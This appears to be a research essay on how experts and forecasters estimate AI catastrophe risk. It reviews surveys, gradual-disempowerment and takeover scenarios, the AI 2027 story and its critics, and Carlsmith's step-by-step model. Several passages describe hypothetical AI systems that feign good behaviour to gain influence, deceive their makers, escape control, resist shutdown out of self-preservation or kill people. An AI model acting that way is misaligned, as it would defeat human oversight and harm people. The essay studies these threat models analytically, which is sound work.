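Researchers' views may have changed a lot since 2023. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In the 2023 survey, 35% said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The questions differ, so the rise may be smaller than it looks.

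*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event. Before the event, their average answer to an adapted version of the broad question was 50.5%, about three times the AI researchers' average in 2023. But these people had chosen to attend an event about the subject, and they picked from ranges such as 40–60% instead of writing a number, so their answers can't show how far AI researchers' estimates have moved.

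A general rise in concern might not change the gap between the broad and control questions. The best new evidence would come from AI Impacts, which surveyed researchers again in 2024 and says it keeps its questions almost identical from year to year. It had not published the results by late March 2026, when the creator of a Manifold prediction market on them, *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), extended the deadline to wait.

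## How do experts divide probability between dramatic and undramatic AI catastrophes?

In a 2020 survey, researchers working on AI safety and governance gave a slow loss of human influence about the same share of the risk as a takeover by a single superintelligent AI. They showed no obvious preference for the more dramatic scenario, although the survey's format could have hidden a small one. Newer surveys are less useful for this comparison because their organisers usually define a catastrophe by the number of deaths, and people could permanently lose their power over the future without dying.

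### Sudden and slow catastrophes

In the best-known scenario, one AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes capable enough to take over the world. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls the risk of such abrupt, large-scale events "decisive" and contrasts it with "accumulative" risk, in which smaller harms from AI, such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, gradually weaken society until one further shock causes a collapse. Although most of the accumulative scenario is undramatic, it also ends in a dramatic event.

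Kasirzadeh also points out that, by the philosopher Toby Ord's definition, an existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". A forecaster who accepts that definition will leave out any catastrophe without a decisive moment, however likely they think it is.

In *What failure looks like*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019) described two other possibilities. The first starts from the fact that machine learning is best at pursuing goals that people can measure. Police want to prevent crime, for example, but an AI system that aims to reduce reported crime might do so by suppressing complaints. As such systems take over more work in companies and governments, they pursue profits, approval ratings and other measures that drift away from what people want. People get richer for a while, so they disagree about whether anything is wrong, and there may be no moment when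 everyone recognises the failure. Countries that slow their adoption of AI fall behind economically and militarily.

In Christiano's second version, training accidentally produces AI systems that seek influence and behave well at first because that is the best way to gain it. Then a war, natural disaster or cyberattack leaves people too weak to recover from a widespread failure, and many systems stop cooperating at once. Christiano says the first version ends with a whimper and the second with a bang. He also warns that any precise picture of a catastrophe is very unlikely to come true.

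*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe that doesn't require any AI system to seek power. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on human work and thought. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI does the work more cheaply, most people lose their main source of income, and firms have less reason to produce what those people want. A government that taxes AI profits instead of wages also has less reason to listen to its citizens.

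These changes reinforce one another because companies that grow rich from AI can use their money to influence laws and public opinion. Eventually people can no longer control resources or affect what happens. The economy might grow throughout, but Kulveit and colleagues think people could still end up unable to afford food or land.

| Scenario | Main agent | Turning point |
|---|---|---|
| A single superintelligence | One AI system | The system becomes far more capable than people |
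| Christiano's sudden failure | Many AI systems that seek influence | Many systems fail together during a crisis |
| Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk | None | A shock causes a collapse |
| Christiano's slow loss of influence | None | None |
| Gradual disempowerment | None | None |

Some specialists have come to expect catastrophes that are harder to tell as a story. The forum post *Catastrophe through Chaos* (2025) says its author once expected something like Christiano's account, with more deception by AI systems, but now thinks the typical catastrophe would be messier, making it hard to point to any single thing that went wrong.

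### Reasons to doubt the slow scenarios

A forecaster can give a slow catastrophe a low probability without being biased. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group describe feedback that worsens the damage but neglect feedback that would slow it. People losing jobs and influence would organise against the change. They might even act before the harm arrived, as customers do when they withdraw their money from a bank they expect to fail. Their resistance could stop the process, reverse it or turn it into an open conflict.

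Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and coordinate, but reply that companies would use their growing wealth to weaken resistance, and that those who kept humans in charge would lose out to those who didn't. This explains how resistance could fail, but not why it probably would. The disagreement depends largely on timing, because strikes and votes are powerful while firms need workers and governments need taxpayers. People who organised early would have a much better chance than people who waited until AI had replaced them.

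Jedlička does not estimate any probabilities, so his argument doesn't show how much lower the estimates should be. If he is right, his argument also complicates good-story bias, because the more likely versions of a slow catastrophe include a struggle between people with opposing aims, and some of them would make good stories.

### What safety researchers thought in 2020

In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent a survey to 135 AI safety and governance researchers, and 75 replied. The respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimated the probability of each possible cause. The six options were a single superintelligence, Christiano's two scenarios, a war made worse by AI, deliberate misuse of AI, and "other scenarios".

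The median was between 10% and 12.5% for each named scenario and 20% for the catch-all. In *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander concluded that no scenario stood out. He was surprised that war and misuse had not ranked above more speculative scenarios such as superintelligence. He also reported that respondents' median probability of any AI catastrophe was about 10%. Multiplying the medians gives roughly 1% for each named scenario and 2% for the catch-all.

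These results count against a strong good-story bias. The superintelligence scenario had received by far the most scrutiny and had a clear villain, yet respondents gave the slow loss of influence about the same probability. They also gave the catch-all category the highest median, whereas the students and mechanics in the fault-tree experiments assigned too little probability to theirs. Some respondents described the scenarios they had in mind, most of which had never appeared in public.

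However, the catch-all could rank first and still have received too little probability. If researchers had thought of only a few of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, its proper share might have been 50%. The catch-all could also include dramatic scenarios, so we can't infer much about undramatic ones from its high rank.

Listing six options also encouraged respondents to split the probability almost equally, at about 16.7% each. This effect, called partition dependence, could have made the named scenarios look closer in probability than respondents believed. If each answer gave 70% weight to the respondent's evidence and 30% to an even split, a 2.5-point gap between two named scenarios would reflect a 3.6-point gap based on the evidence alone. The catch-all would have fallen from about 21% to 20%.

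A much stronger pull toward the even split seems unlikely. To shrink a 10-point gap to 2.5 points, the even split would need 75% of the weight, and then nobody could give any scenario less than 12.5%. But 96% of respondents gave at least one scenario 10% or less, and 64% gave at least three scenarios that little. Most respondents therefore distinguished between the scenarios. The medians were similar largely because respondents disagreed about which scenarios were likely. At least one person gave each scenario 70% or more.

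Similar medians wouldn't prove that the researchers were unbiased, even if nothing had pulled them towards an even split, because nobody knows the right probabilities. If the evidence favoured the slow scenario three to one, giving it the same probability as the superintelligence scenario would be a serious mistake.

The choice and wording of the options also put the slow scenario at a disadvantage. It was the only clearly undramatic scenario among the five. If Clarke, Carlier and Schuett had split it into separate losses of economic, cultural and political influence, the three together would probably have received more probability. The slow scenario also counted only if neither the superintelligence scenario nor Christiano's sudden failure occurred. Christiano expected his two problems to interact, so a slow loss of influence that ended in a sudden failure would have counted entirely as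 sudden.

Sixty-nine percent of respondents said they had lowered their estimate for the superintelligence scenario since their first year in the field. One likely reason is that almost all the alternatives had become prominent only in the previous four years or so. If so, researchers may once have given superintelligence too much probability because few other scenarios were available, whether or not they found its story compelling. But respondents were recalling their past opinions, which people often do badly.

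The respondents were also unsure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, where 0 meant answering at random. According to Alexander, they tended to give slightly more probability to scenarios close to their own work, with policy researchers more worried about war and misuse. In a survey of a single field, this tendency could look like a preference for certain stories.

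### Forecasts that count deaths

The survey is more than six years old, and AI has changed a lot since. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports more recent forecasts, from the ninth wave of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In May and June 2026, the institute asked AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about several kinds of harm. It counted an AI-related disaster as a catastrophe only if more than a tenth of the world's population died within five years. The experts' median forecasts depended heavily on how fast AI progresses.

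| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best people | 1% | 5% | 10% |

With rapid progress, the experts estimated a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI, compared with about 30% if progress was slow. Forecasters wrote that rapid progress would leave society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

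These forecasts don't cover a slow loss of human influence, because people could lose all their power without dying early. Even a slow decline that did kill people might not count, because if AI caused an extra 1% of people to die every year, it would kill only about 5% in any five-year period.

The panel's question about democracy is closer to the slow scenario. The median expert gave roughly a 25% chance that, if AI progresses rapidly, two of the eight democracies now among the ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. That is much higher than the 5% for a deadly catastrophe by 2050, but it doesn't show that experts consider slow catastrophes more likely, because authoritarian governments can fall and can also come to power in a sudden coup.

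The superforecasters weren't generally less worried about AI than the experts. They gave a median chance of 70% that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. Experts gave 62% and the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure to cause such an event. A power failure caused by a faulty system isn't a dramatic story, yet both superforecasters and experts considered harm on this scale more likely than not.

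MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes a survey that included more gradual harms. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts rated 24 AI risks in three rounds, seeing one another's answers and reasons between rounds. The survey counted an outcome as catastrophic if it involved, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or the collapse of democratic norms. The table gives the average probability of such an outcome by 2030 for five of the risks.

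| Risk | Current practices continue | Practical safety measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 22% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| AI that pursues unintended goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 17% | 7% |

Concentration of power needs no turning point, but it scored about as high as AI that pursues unintended goals, the risk closest to a robot uprising. The experts also put the chance that inequality and unemployment would cause a catastrophe at more than 10%, even with safety measures. But loss of human agency and autonomy, the risk closest to gradual disempowerment, was not among the five most severe. The experts may have discounted it because it is undramatic, but five years is also a short time for people to gradually lose control of their institutions.

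These scores are hard to compare because experts rated only the risks they knew about, so different people judged different risks. The researchers also acknowledged that experts might find it harder to imagine a gradual social change reaching the threshold than a security disaster. This difficulty, which students also had when they tried to imagine an inflamed liver, could lower the estimates for slow harms.

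### Could stories explain the gap between experts and superforecasters?

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, AI experts gave a median 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while superforecasters gave 0.38%. People who work on AI risk read and discuss many takeover scenarios, and this repeated exposure might have raised their estimates. About 42% of the tournament's experts, compared with 9% of superforecasters, had attended an effective altruism meetup, where AI risk is a common topic.

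But people who already worry about AI are more likely to attend such events, which probably helps explain why the Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gave high estimates before hearing the speakers.

The tournament's other forecasts also make an explanation that applies only to AI stories less convincing. These are the medians for human extinction by 2100, some taken from readers' comments on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

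| Cause of extinction | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 |
| Any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |

The gap between the groups was largest for AI in percentage points, but the ratio of their estimates was almost the same for nuclear war. People who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for nuclear war and biological risks, so a more general difference between the groups probably explains much of the gap. That difference could still involve stories, since there are many about nuclear war too, but it isn't just the effect of reading about AI takeovers.

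Few people changed their minds during the tournament, despite payments for persuading others. One participant blamed the written discussion, recalling hasty notes and waits of more than a week for feedback. Another suspected that team loyalties had made people stubborn. A reader noted that 51% of experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters, and suggested that those who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas.

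Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute then gave a smaller group more time and better ways to talk. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, read background material, held video calls and looked for questions that would reveal why they disagreed. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the typical concerned participant.

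| Group median | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same question, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI better than people at most economically relevant work by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Year when AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The sceptics studied the case for concern for weeks and could summarise it well, but their median rose by only 0.02 percentage points. Brief exposure to stories therefore doesn't seem to explain the gap, although years among people who take those stories seriously might have a larger effect. Slow discussion and poor understanding don't convincingly explain it either. The groups also agreed that AI would become powerful this century, so the sceptics weren't simply expecting less capable technology.

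The groups came much closer to agreeing when the researchers asked about a wider range of harms, including large falls in population and very low well-being as well as extinction, over a thousand years. Both the range of harms and the time limit changed, so the comparison can't show which mattered more. But the sceptics evidently objected more to the idea of a rapid, near-total catastrophe than to the idea that AI could do severe harm.

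The original question excluded most undramatic catastrophes. It counted an outcome as an existential catastrophe only if humanity went extinct or if, for at least a million years, the world population stayed below one million or annual economic output stayed below $1 trillion. A future in which people lost all their influence while the economy boomed would not count. The organisers had wanted a broader definition but struggled to find a clear test for a permanent dystopia. Forecasts may therefore leave out a slow catastrophe that is hard to turn into a question, even if forecasters consider it likely.

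The participants themselves explained their positions in terms of their views of the world. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group pointed out that the arrival of humans drove many large animals extinct. They also disagreed about how often AI would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The concerned group gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, which the sceptics considered unreliable for predicting the future.

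This last difference could mean that the concerned group found coherent chains of events too convincing. But a commenter on the results noted that anyone predicting a break with the past has to explain why it would happen, whereas a sceptic can rely on precedent. The concerned group also said that many things had to go right for humanity to survive, and on that view survival is the outcome that depends on a long chain of events. Another commenter suspected that people enjoy feeling important in a story of damnation and salvation. Rosenberg and colleagues left the influence of different stories about AI to future research.

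### Familiar ideas and a vivid reading

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) studied exposure more directly. Field emailed 1,090 people with machine learning experience, including some safety researchers, and 111 took part. Their beliefs formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that people could control or switch off, while the other expected advanced systems to act as agents and develop a drive for self-preservation.

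People in the second cluster knew more AI safety concepts. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like resources and their own survival. The more familiar respondents were with this idea, the less they agreed that people overstate catastrophic risks. The correlation was −0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in their answers. Learning the idea may have made respondents worry, or they may have read about it because they were already worried.

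Random assignment can separate these explanations. Field randomly assigned participants to read one of four texts, including a vivid account of the near future from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* and a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Participants rated nine statements about AI before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the vivid account produced much the same response as the news article.

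Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text. A comparison between two groups of that size would miss a true difference smaller than about 0.6 standard deviations more than half the time, and vivid messages changed attitudes by only about 0.17 in earlier research. The test therefore can't rule out an ordinary effect of vividness. It also measured how much people agreed with statements, several of which concerned AI systems with their own drives, rather than what probabilities they assigned. Someone who thought of AI as a tool but feared a slow loss of human influence could have appeared unconcerned when responding to those statements.

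In the written comments, one participant said the main misconception about catastrophic risk was that it came from rogue AI rather than from "slow structural harms to society that accumulate". Another dismissed the assigned reading as "the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and a third complained about the idea that AI would try to eliminate humans "like many movies". If many experts react this way, a scenario's resemblance to a film could lower the probability they assign to a takeover. Field published only selected comments, so they don't show how common this reaction is.

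## Do detailed AI stories mislead their readers or inform them?

Detailed AI stories both mislead and inform their readers, judging by AI 2027, the best-known example. Many readers mistook its date for a firm prediction, but its detail let people compare it with events and find mistakes. There is much less evidence on whether such stories change how likely readers think a catastrophe is.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI could go from clumsy assistants in mid-2025 to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at every mental task, by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and Lifland is a forecaster with a strong record. In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research, and China steals one of its models. Researchers then find signs that the newest system, Agent-4, is working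 against them, and somebody leaks their memo to the New York Times. A committee must decide whether to slow down. In one ending it carries on, and in 2030 the AI systems kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other it slows down, and people stay in control.

The scenario has the features of a story, including a villain and a turning point. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging, and the authors joke that "the fun parts of the story are his". Almost a million people visited the website within weeks. Vice President JD Vance read the scenario, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

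### One period at a time

The team wrote the story one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. They then discarded this version and repeated the process. About 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people informed the work. The team wrote the catastrophic ending first, because it seemed the most plausible, and added the hopeful one later.

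Filan (2026), in *50*, the fiftieth episode of a podcast on AI risk, asked Lifland how likely the story was meant to be. Lifland said the team wanted it to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, and that writing down the most likely event for each month would not achieve this. If something very strange has a 3% chance of happening each month, the best guess for every month is that nothing strange happens, but the chance of at least one strange event in two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. A story made only of best guesses would therefore probably be duller than the real future, which is the opposite of good-story bias. Lifland thought the team had probably included too few strange events, although each extra one would have given critics something to attack.

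The plot also limited how closely the story could follow the team's forecasts. The team finished its forecasts of computing power early and used them in the story. Its forecasts of when AI would automate research came later, when moving the plot by a year would have meant a lot of rewriting, so the team changed little. By publication, Kokotajlo's median forecast had already moved from 2027 to 2028.

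### Why the most likely path comes early

The authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year, or the mode. A median is the date by which a forecaster gives an event a 50% chance of having happened, and it can be much later than the mode.

Suppose three advances must happen one after another. Each has a 60% chance of taking one year, and a 10% chance for each of two, three, four and five years. The most likely path is the one without delays, which takes three years and has a probability of 0.6³, or 21.6%.

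| Years until all three advances | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 21.6% | 10.8% | 12.6% | 14.5% | 16.5% | 24.0% |

Three years is the most likely result, but the median is six. Each delay is unlikely, but so many are possible that at least one will probably occur, and no step can finish early enough to make up for it. A writer who always picks the most likely next event will leave out every delay.

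Newspapers had trouble with this distinction. In January 2026 the Irish Examiner reported, in *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that several newspapers had compared their old mode (the single most likely year) with newer medians or model results, and that some had implied the team was once confident about 2027. Their medians had also moved later, so the headlines were partly right. The table shows when each forecaster expected AI to match top human experts at virtually all mental tasks.

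| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The forecasts then moved back toward earlier dates. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. Coding counts as fully automated when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August 2026 the team said its forecasts had moved slightly earlier again.

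### Checking the story against events

*AI 2027* defends its method partly by saying that concrete predictions let people see later who was right. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at roughly 65% of the pace in the story.

| In the story | What happened |
|---|---|
| The best AI scores 85% on a coding test, SWE-bench Verified, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
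| The leading company earns $18 billion a year | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion by June 2025 | OpenAI reached this by October |
| Rivals are three to nine months behind the leader | The top American companies were within about two months of each other |

The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo first averaged within categories so that seven predictions about computing power would not dominate the result. The median of the 15 individual predictions was 84%. They also graded their own work, and some of their wording was loose enough to make a favorable grade easier. A reader commented that they had counted as correct a prediction that companies would update models "frequently", though they had never defined how often that was.

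Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that by August 2026 the pace was about 70% to 90% of that in the story. They graded the section on mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", as more of a miss, because the Chinese government had apparently not merged the country's AI projects. The same section put the best Chinese models about six months behind the American ones, close to the gap of about seven months in an analysis they cited. Their largest error concerned public attention to AI, which had not risen in the survey they used.

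Progress may have sped up since. The August update put the best AI at 161 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and assumed growth of 15 points a year. The Epoch Brief of November 11, 2026 gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174. That 13-point rise in three months is well above the assumed rate, though three months is a short time to judge a trend.

This kind of grading works best when events follow the story's plot but happen faster or slower than predicted. Kokotajlo checks whether events are roughly on track and then moves his forecast earlier or later. A figure such as 75% of the predicted speed makes sense for test scores and revenue, but not for an event that may never happen, such as a government taking over its AI industry. The story's most important claims, about AI that deceives its makers and escapes their control, also concern 2027 and later,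 so good marks for 2025 and 2026 are weak evidence for them.

### What the critics object to

In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that the storytelling makes a weak forecast convincing, with narrative techniques "really carrying the weight". For example, where readers might expect to learn how Agent-3 works, they learn that the president has seen it in a briefing. With help from the novelist Ewan Morrison, Marcus also noticed that the language is fairly neutral at first and becomes emotional later. This reminded him of the Linda problem, because people love vivid scenarios but are bad at estimating probabilities from them.

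Marcus's best evidence is in the scenario's appendix, where all the forecasters allowed that AI better than any human coder might arrive much later than 2027, possibly after 2050. Only one gave it even a 50% chance of arriving by 2027. Marcus says the story never conveys this uncertainty. The authors did state their uncertainty several times on the page, but judging by the press coverage, many readers missed or forgot it.

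Marcus's arithmetic is less convincing. He supposes that the scenario needs eight independent developments, each with a 5% chance, and multiplies them to get about 1 in 26 billion. He chose the 5% for illustration and called it generous. The developments aren't independent, since an AI that speeds up research makes the next advance more likely. If each had a 50% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the result would be 0.4%, about 100 million times higher. Marcus also points out that one late step would delay the whole timeline, but the catastrophe could still happen later.

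One of his predictions has been less accurate than the scenario's. He expected AI agents that help with research to spend years as demonstrations that still needed debugging. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that AI made their coding four times as fast. Lifland and colleagues suspect that employees exaggerate, but Kokotajlo still estimated a doubling.

The other main critic, a computational physicist who writes as titotal, ignored the plot and examined the computer model behind the date. titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, concentrates on a curve for the length of task that AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. The forecasters gave about 40% probability to a version in which each doubling of that length takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the time needed for infinitely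 many doublings is

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months.

On this curve, AI takes less than four years to become able to complete tasks of any length, however short the tasks it starts with. When a Reddit user changed the starting length from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the full model still gave mid-2026 as the most likely time for superhuman coders to arrive, although its median moved to 2035. titotal found no good evidence for the curve and suspected that the scenario spread because it combined a compelling story with research that looked rigorous.

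Lifland checked titotal's article for factual errors before publication and accepted some of its criticisms. By July 2025 he had moved his median from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model. He told Filan that he still disagreed with basically all of titotal's arguments about the value of such exercises. *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply by someone who had also distrusted the curve, praises titotal's critique but defends imperfect models as useful.

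The August 2026 forecasts use two further methods, based on how much AI speeds up coding and on AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates. The team found this encouraging but admitted that they might have chosen inputs that confirmed what they already believed.

titotal's criticism concerns when AI will become superhuman. It doesn't address whether such an AI would turn on people, which the story presents in the same confident voice but supports with different and more speculative reasoning.

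### The exact story and others like it

When critics say the scenario is very improbable, its authors agree. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that it described the future that seemed most likely to the team, but that the real future would probably be quite different in many ways. He said they would have described a whole range of futures if they had had unlimited time. On this view, the story represents a class of similar futures, much as scenarios do in scenario planning.

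The probability of a class of futures is the sum of the probabilities of the distinct futures in it, so it can be high even if each future is extremely unlikely. It also depends on which futures the class includes. If a scenario makes ten independent claims, each with a 70% chance of being right, as in the earlier example, there is about a 3% chance that all ten are right but about a 65% chance that at least seven are.

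| What counts as the scenario coming true | Probability |
|---|---|
| All ten claims are right | 3% |
| At least eight are right | 38% |
| At least seven are right | 65% |
| At least five are right | 95% |

The claim that "something like this will happen" has no definite probability until somebody says how far events may differ from the story. If they decide afterwards, they can count almost any result as a success. Some details also matter more than others. If superhuman AI arrives in 2033 and kills everyone, a story that gave a different date will still have predicted the disaster its authors feared.

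Lifland gave rough probabilities for some of the details. He recalled that the team gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals it assigned to the AI. He put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans at less than 50%, because keeping them alive would take so few of its resources. He placed the point of no return in late 2027, more than two years before the killing. During those years, officials may still formally approve decisions, but they have little real power because the AI systems run nearly everything.

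The scenario therefore contains a much less dramatic catastrophe, in which people lose control and nobody dies. Readers who find the biological weapon far-fetched might also dismiss this loss of control, while those who find the weapon convincing might prepare for an attack and overlook the handover of decisions that made it possible.

Other stories could have shown the range of outcomes in the class. The authors offered thousands of dollars in prizes for alternative scenarios, but Lifland was disappointed by how little good work followed. Much of the class therefore remained undescribed, and people tend to underestimate the probability of undescribed outcomes.

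Writing one path in detail did show the authors a possible obstacle to slowing AI development. They tried for a while to write a hopeful ending in which people had more than two or three months to make AI safe, but gave up because they couldn't make the international politics believable. A vague call to slow down would have hidden this difficulty. However, it may only reflect what a few writers found believable, because more than 1,100 employees of AI companies have since asked the American government to back international work on slowing AI development.

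The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel shows how easily a description meant to represent a range of futures can be treated as a single story. In 2025 the panel's members read three descriptions of AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant. In the rapid one, it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks and develops new cures for cancer on its own. The institute asked members what percentage of the panel would choose each description in 2030 as the best match for reality. The average answer was 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow, and the institute first reported these figures as the probabilities of the scenarios.

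But a description can be the best match without being accurate. If AI discovers cures but writes bad novels, the rapid description might still be the closest of the three. If AI progresses less than the slow description says, members would still have to choose that description because it is the slowest option.

A share of votes isn't a probability either. An expert should answer 30% whether they are certain that 30% of the panel will choose the slow description or think that result only slightly more likely than not. After readers objected, the institute changed its report to say what the experts had been asked.

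### Dismissing a forecast as science fiction

Resemblance to a story may also make people trust a forecast less. Marcus compares the scenario's technical terms to Star Trek's "positronic brain" and calls the step to Agent-3 "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo". One of his other objections doesn't depend on this resemblance. He argues that companies can produce practice problems for mathematics because they can check the answers, but can't do the same for questions about wars or tariffs.

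A scenario's resemblance to fiction is a good reason to lower its estimated probability only if fiction had raised the estimate. If somebody moved from 5% to 10% because an AI takeover felt familiar from films, they should go back to 5%. They have no reason to go to zero, because a scenario that would make an entertaining film can still happen.

Professional forecasters at FutureSearch studied the AI 2027 models before publication and found the scenario far-fetched. A year later, one of them wrote that many specific predictions "seem scarily close to our reality". This suggests that how strange a scenario feels is a poor guide to what AI will do. But the forecasters had given ordinary reasons for expecting slower progress, such as research bottlenecks and government intervention, so the episode doesn't show that they had dismissed the scenario as science fiction.

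Field's study includes complaints about movie plots, but it doesn't show how much that reaction lowers probability estimates. An experiment could present the same forecast to some people as a dry report and to others as a thriller, then ask both groups for a probability. If the thriller lowered estimates among people who watch a lot of science fiction and raised them among others, the average might hide both effects.

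### Before and after a talk at Harvard

Field's experiment with different readings was too small to rule out a moderate effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* had more participants and asked for probabilities, but had no comparison group. It reports on an event at Harvard in March 2026, where Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes. A moderator then discussed the arguments with him and raised objections for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions.

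Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the average probability of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people chose a higher range, six chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change, because people chose from wide ranges and 70% is the middle of the next range up.

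| Familiarity with the topic beforehand | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The groups had started with similar estimates, so a lower starting point does not explain why newcomers moved more. The pattern fits people learning new arguments, since those who knew the subject had less to learn. But newcomers may also have been more willing to go along with a confident speaker, or to give the answer that seemed expected at the event. The expert row covers ten people, only two of whom changed their answer.

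Soares also co-wrote the study. About 180 people attended, and 40 answered only the first survey. If those who found the talk unconvincing were more likely to skip the second survey, the average rise is too high. Respondents were also told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely without outside interference, so their answers aren't estimates of the overall risk.

The event was mostly argument and discussion, so it can't isolate the effect of a story. But it does show that an hour on the subject can raise people's estimates and make them more confident in those estimates. Average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and by 0.80 among participants who had known only a little about the subject. Kuhn and Sniezek's students also became more confident after reading scenarios.

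## Does breaking a catastrophe into steps correct the bias or reverse it?

Breaking a catastrophe into steps can correct an estimate that a good story has raised, but it can also push the estimate too low. The resulting estimate leaves out any catastrophe that doesn't follow those steps. The best-known example, for instance, leaves out the slow loss of human influence.

Breaking a scenario into steps is the usual remedy for the conjunction fallacy. A forecaster lists everything that must happen for the scenario to come true, estimates the chance of each step assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies the estimates. This keeps the forecast consistent with the conjunction rule.

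### Six steps to a catastrophe

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) uses a series of steps to estimate the chance that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070. The report concerns systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science or persuasion, and that carry out plans and understand what they could gain from having power. Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation where Carlsmith worked, later paid for a group of superforecasters to estimate the probabilities of the same steps. The table shows their median forecasts from May 2023. Each running total is the product of the probabilities up to that step.

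| Step, assuming the earlier ones | Carlsmith | Running total | Superforecasters | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a reasonable cost | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
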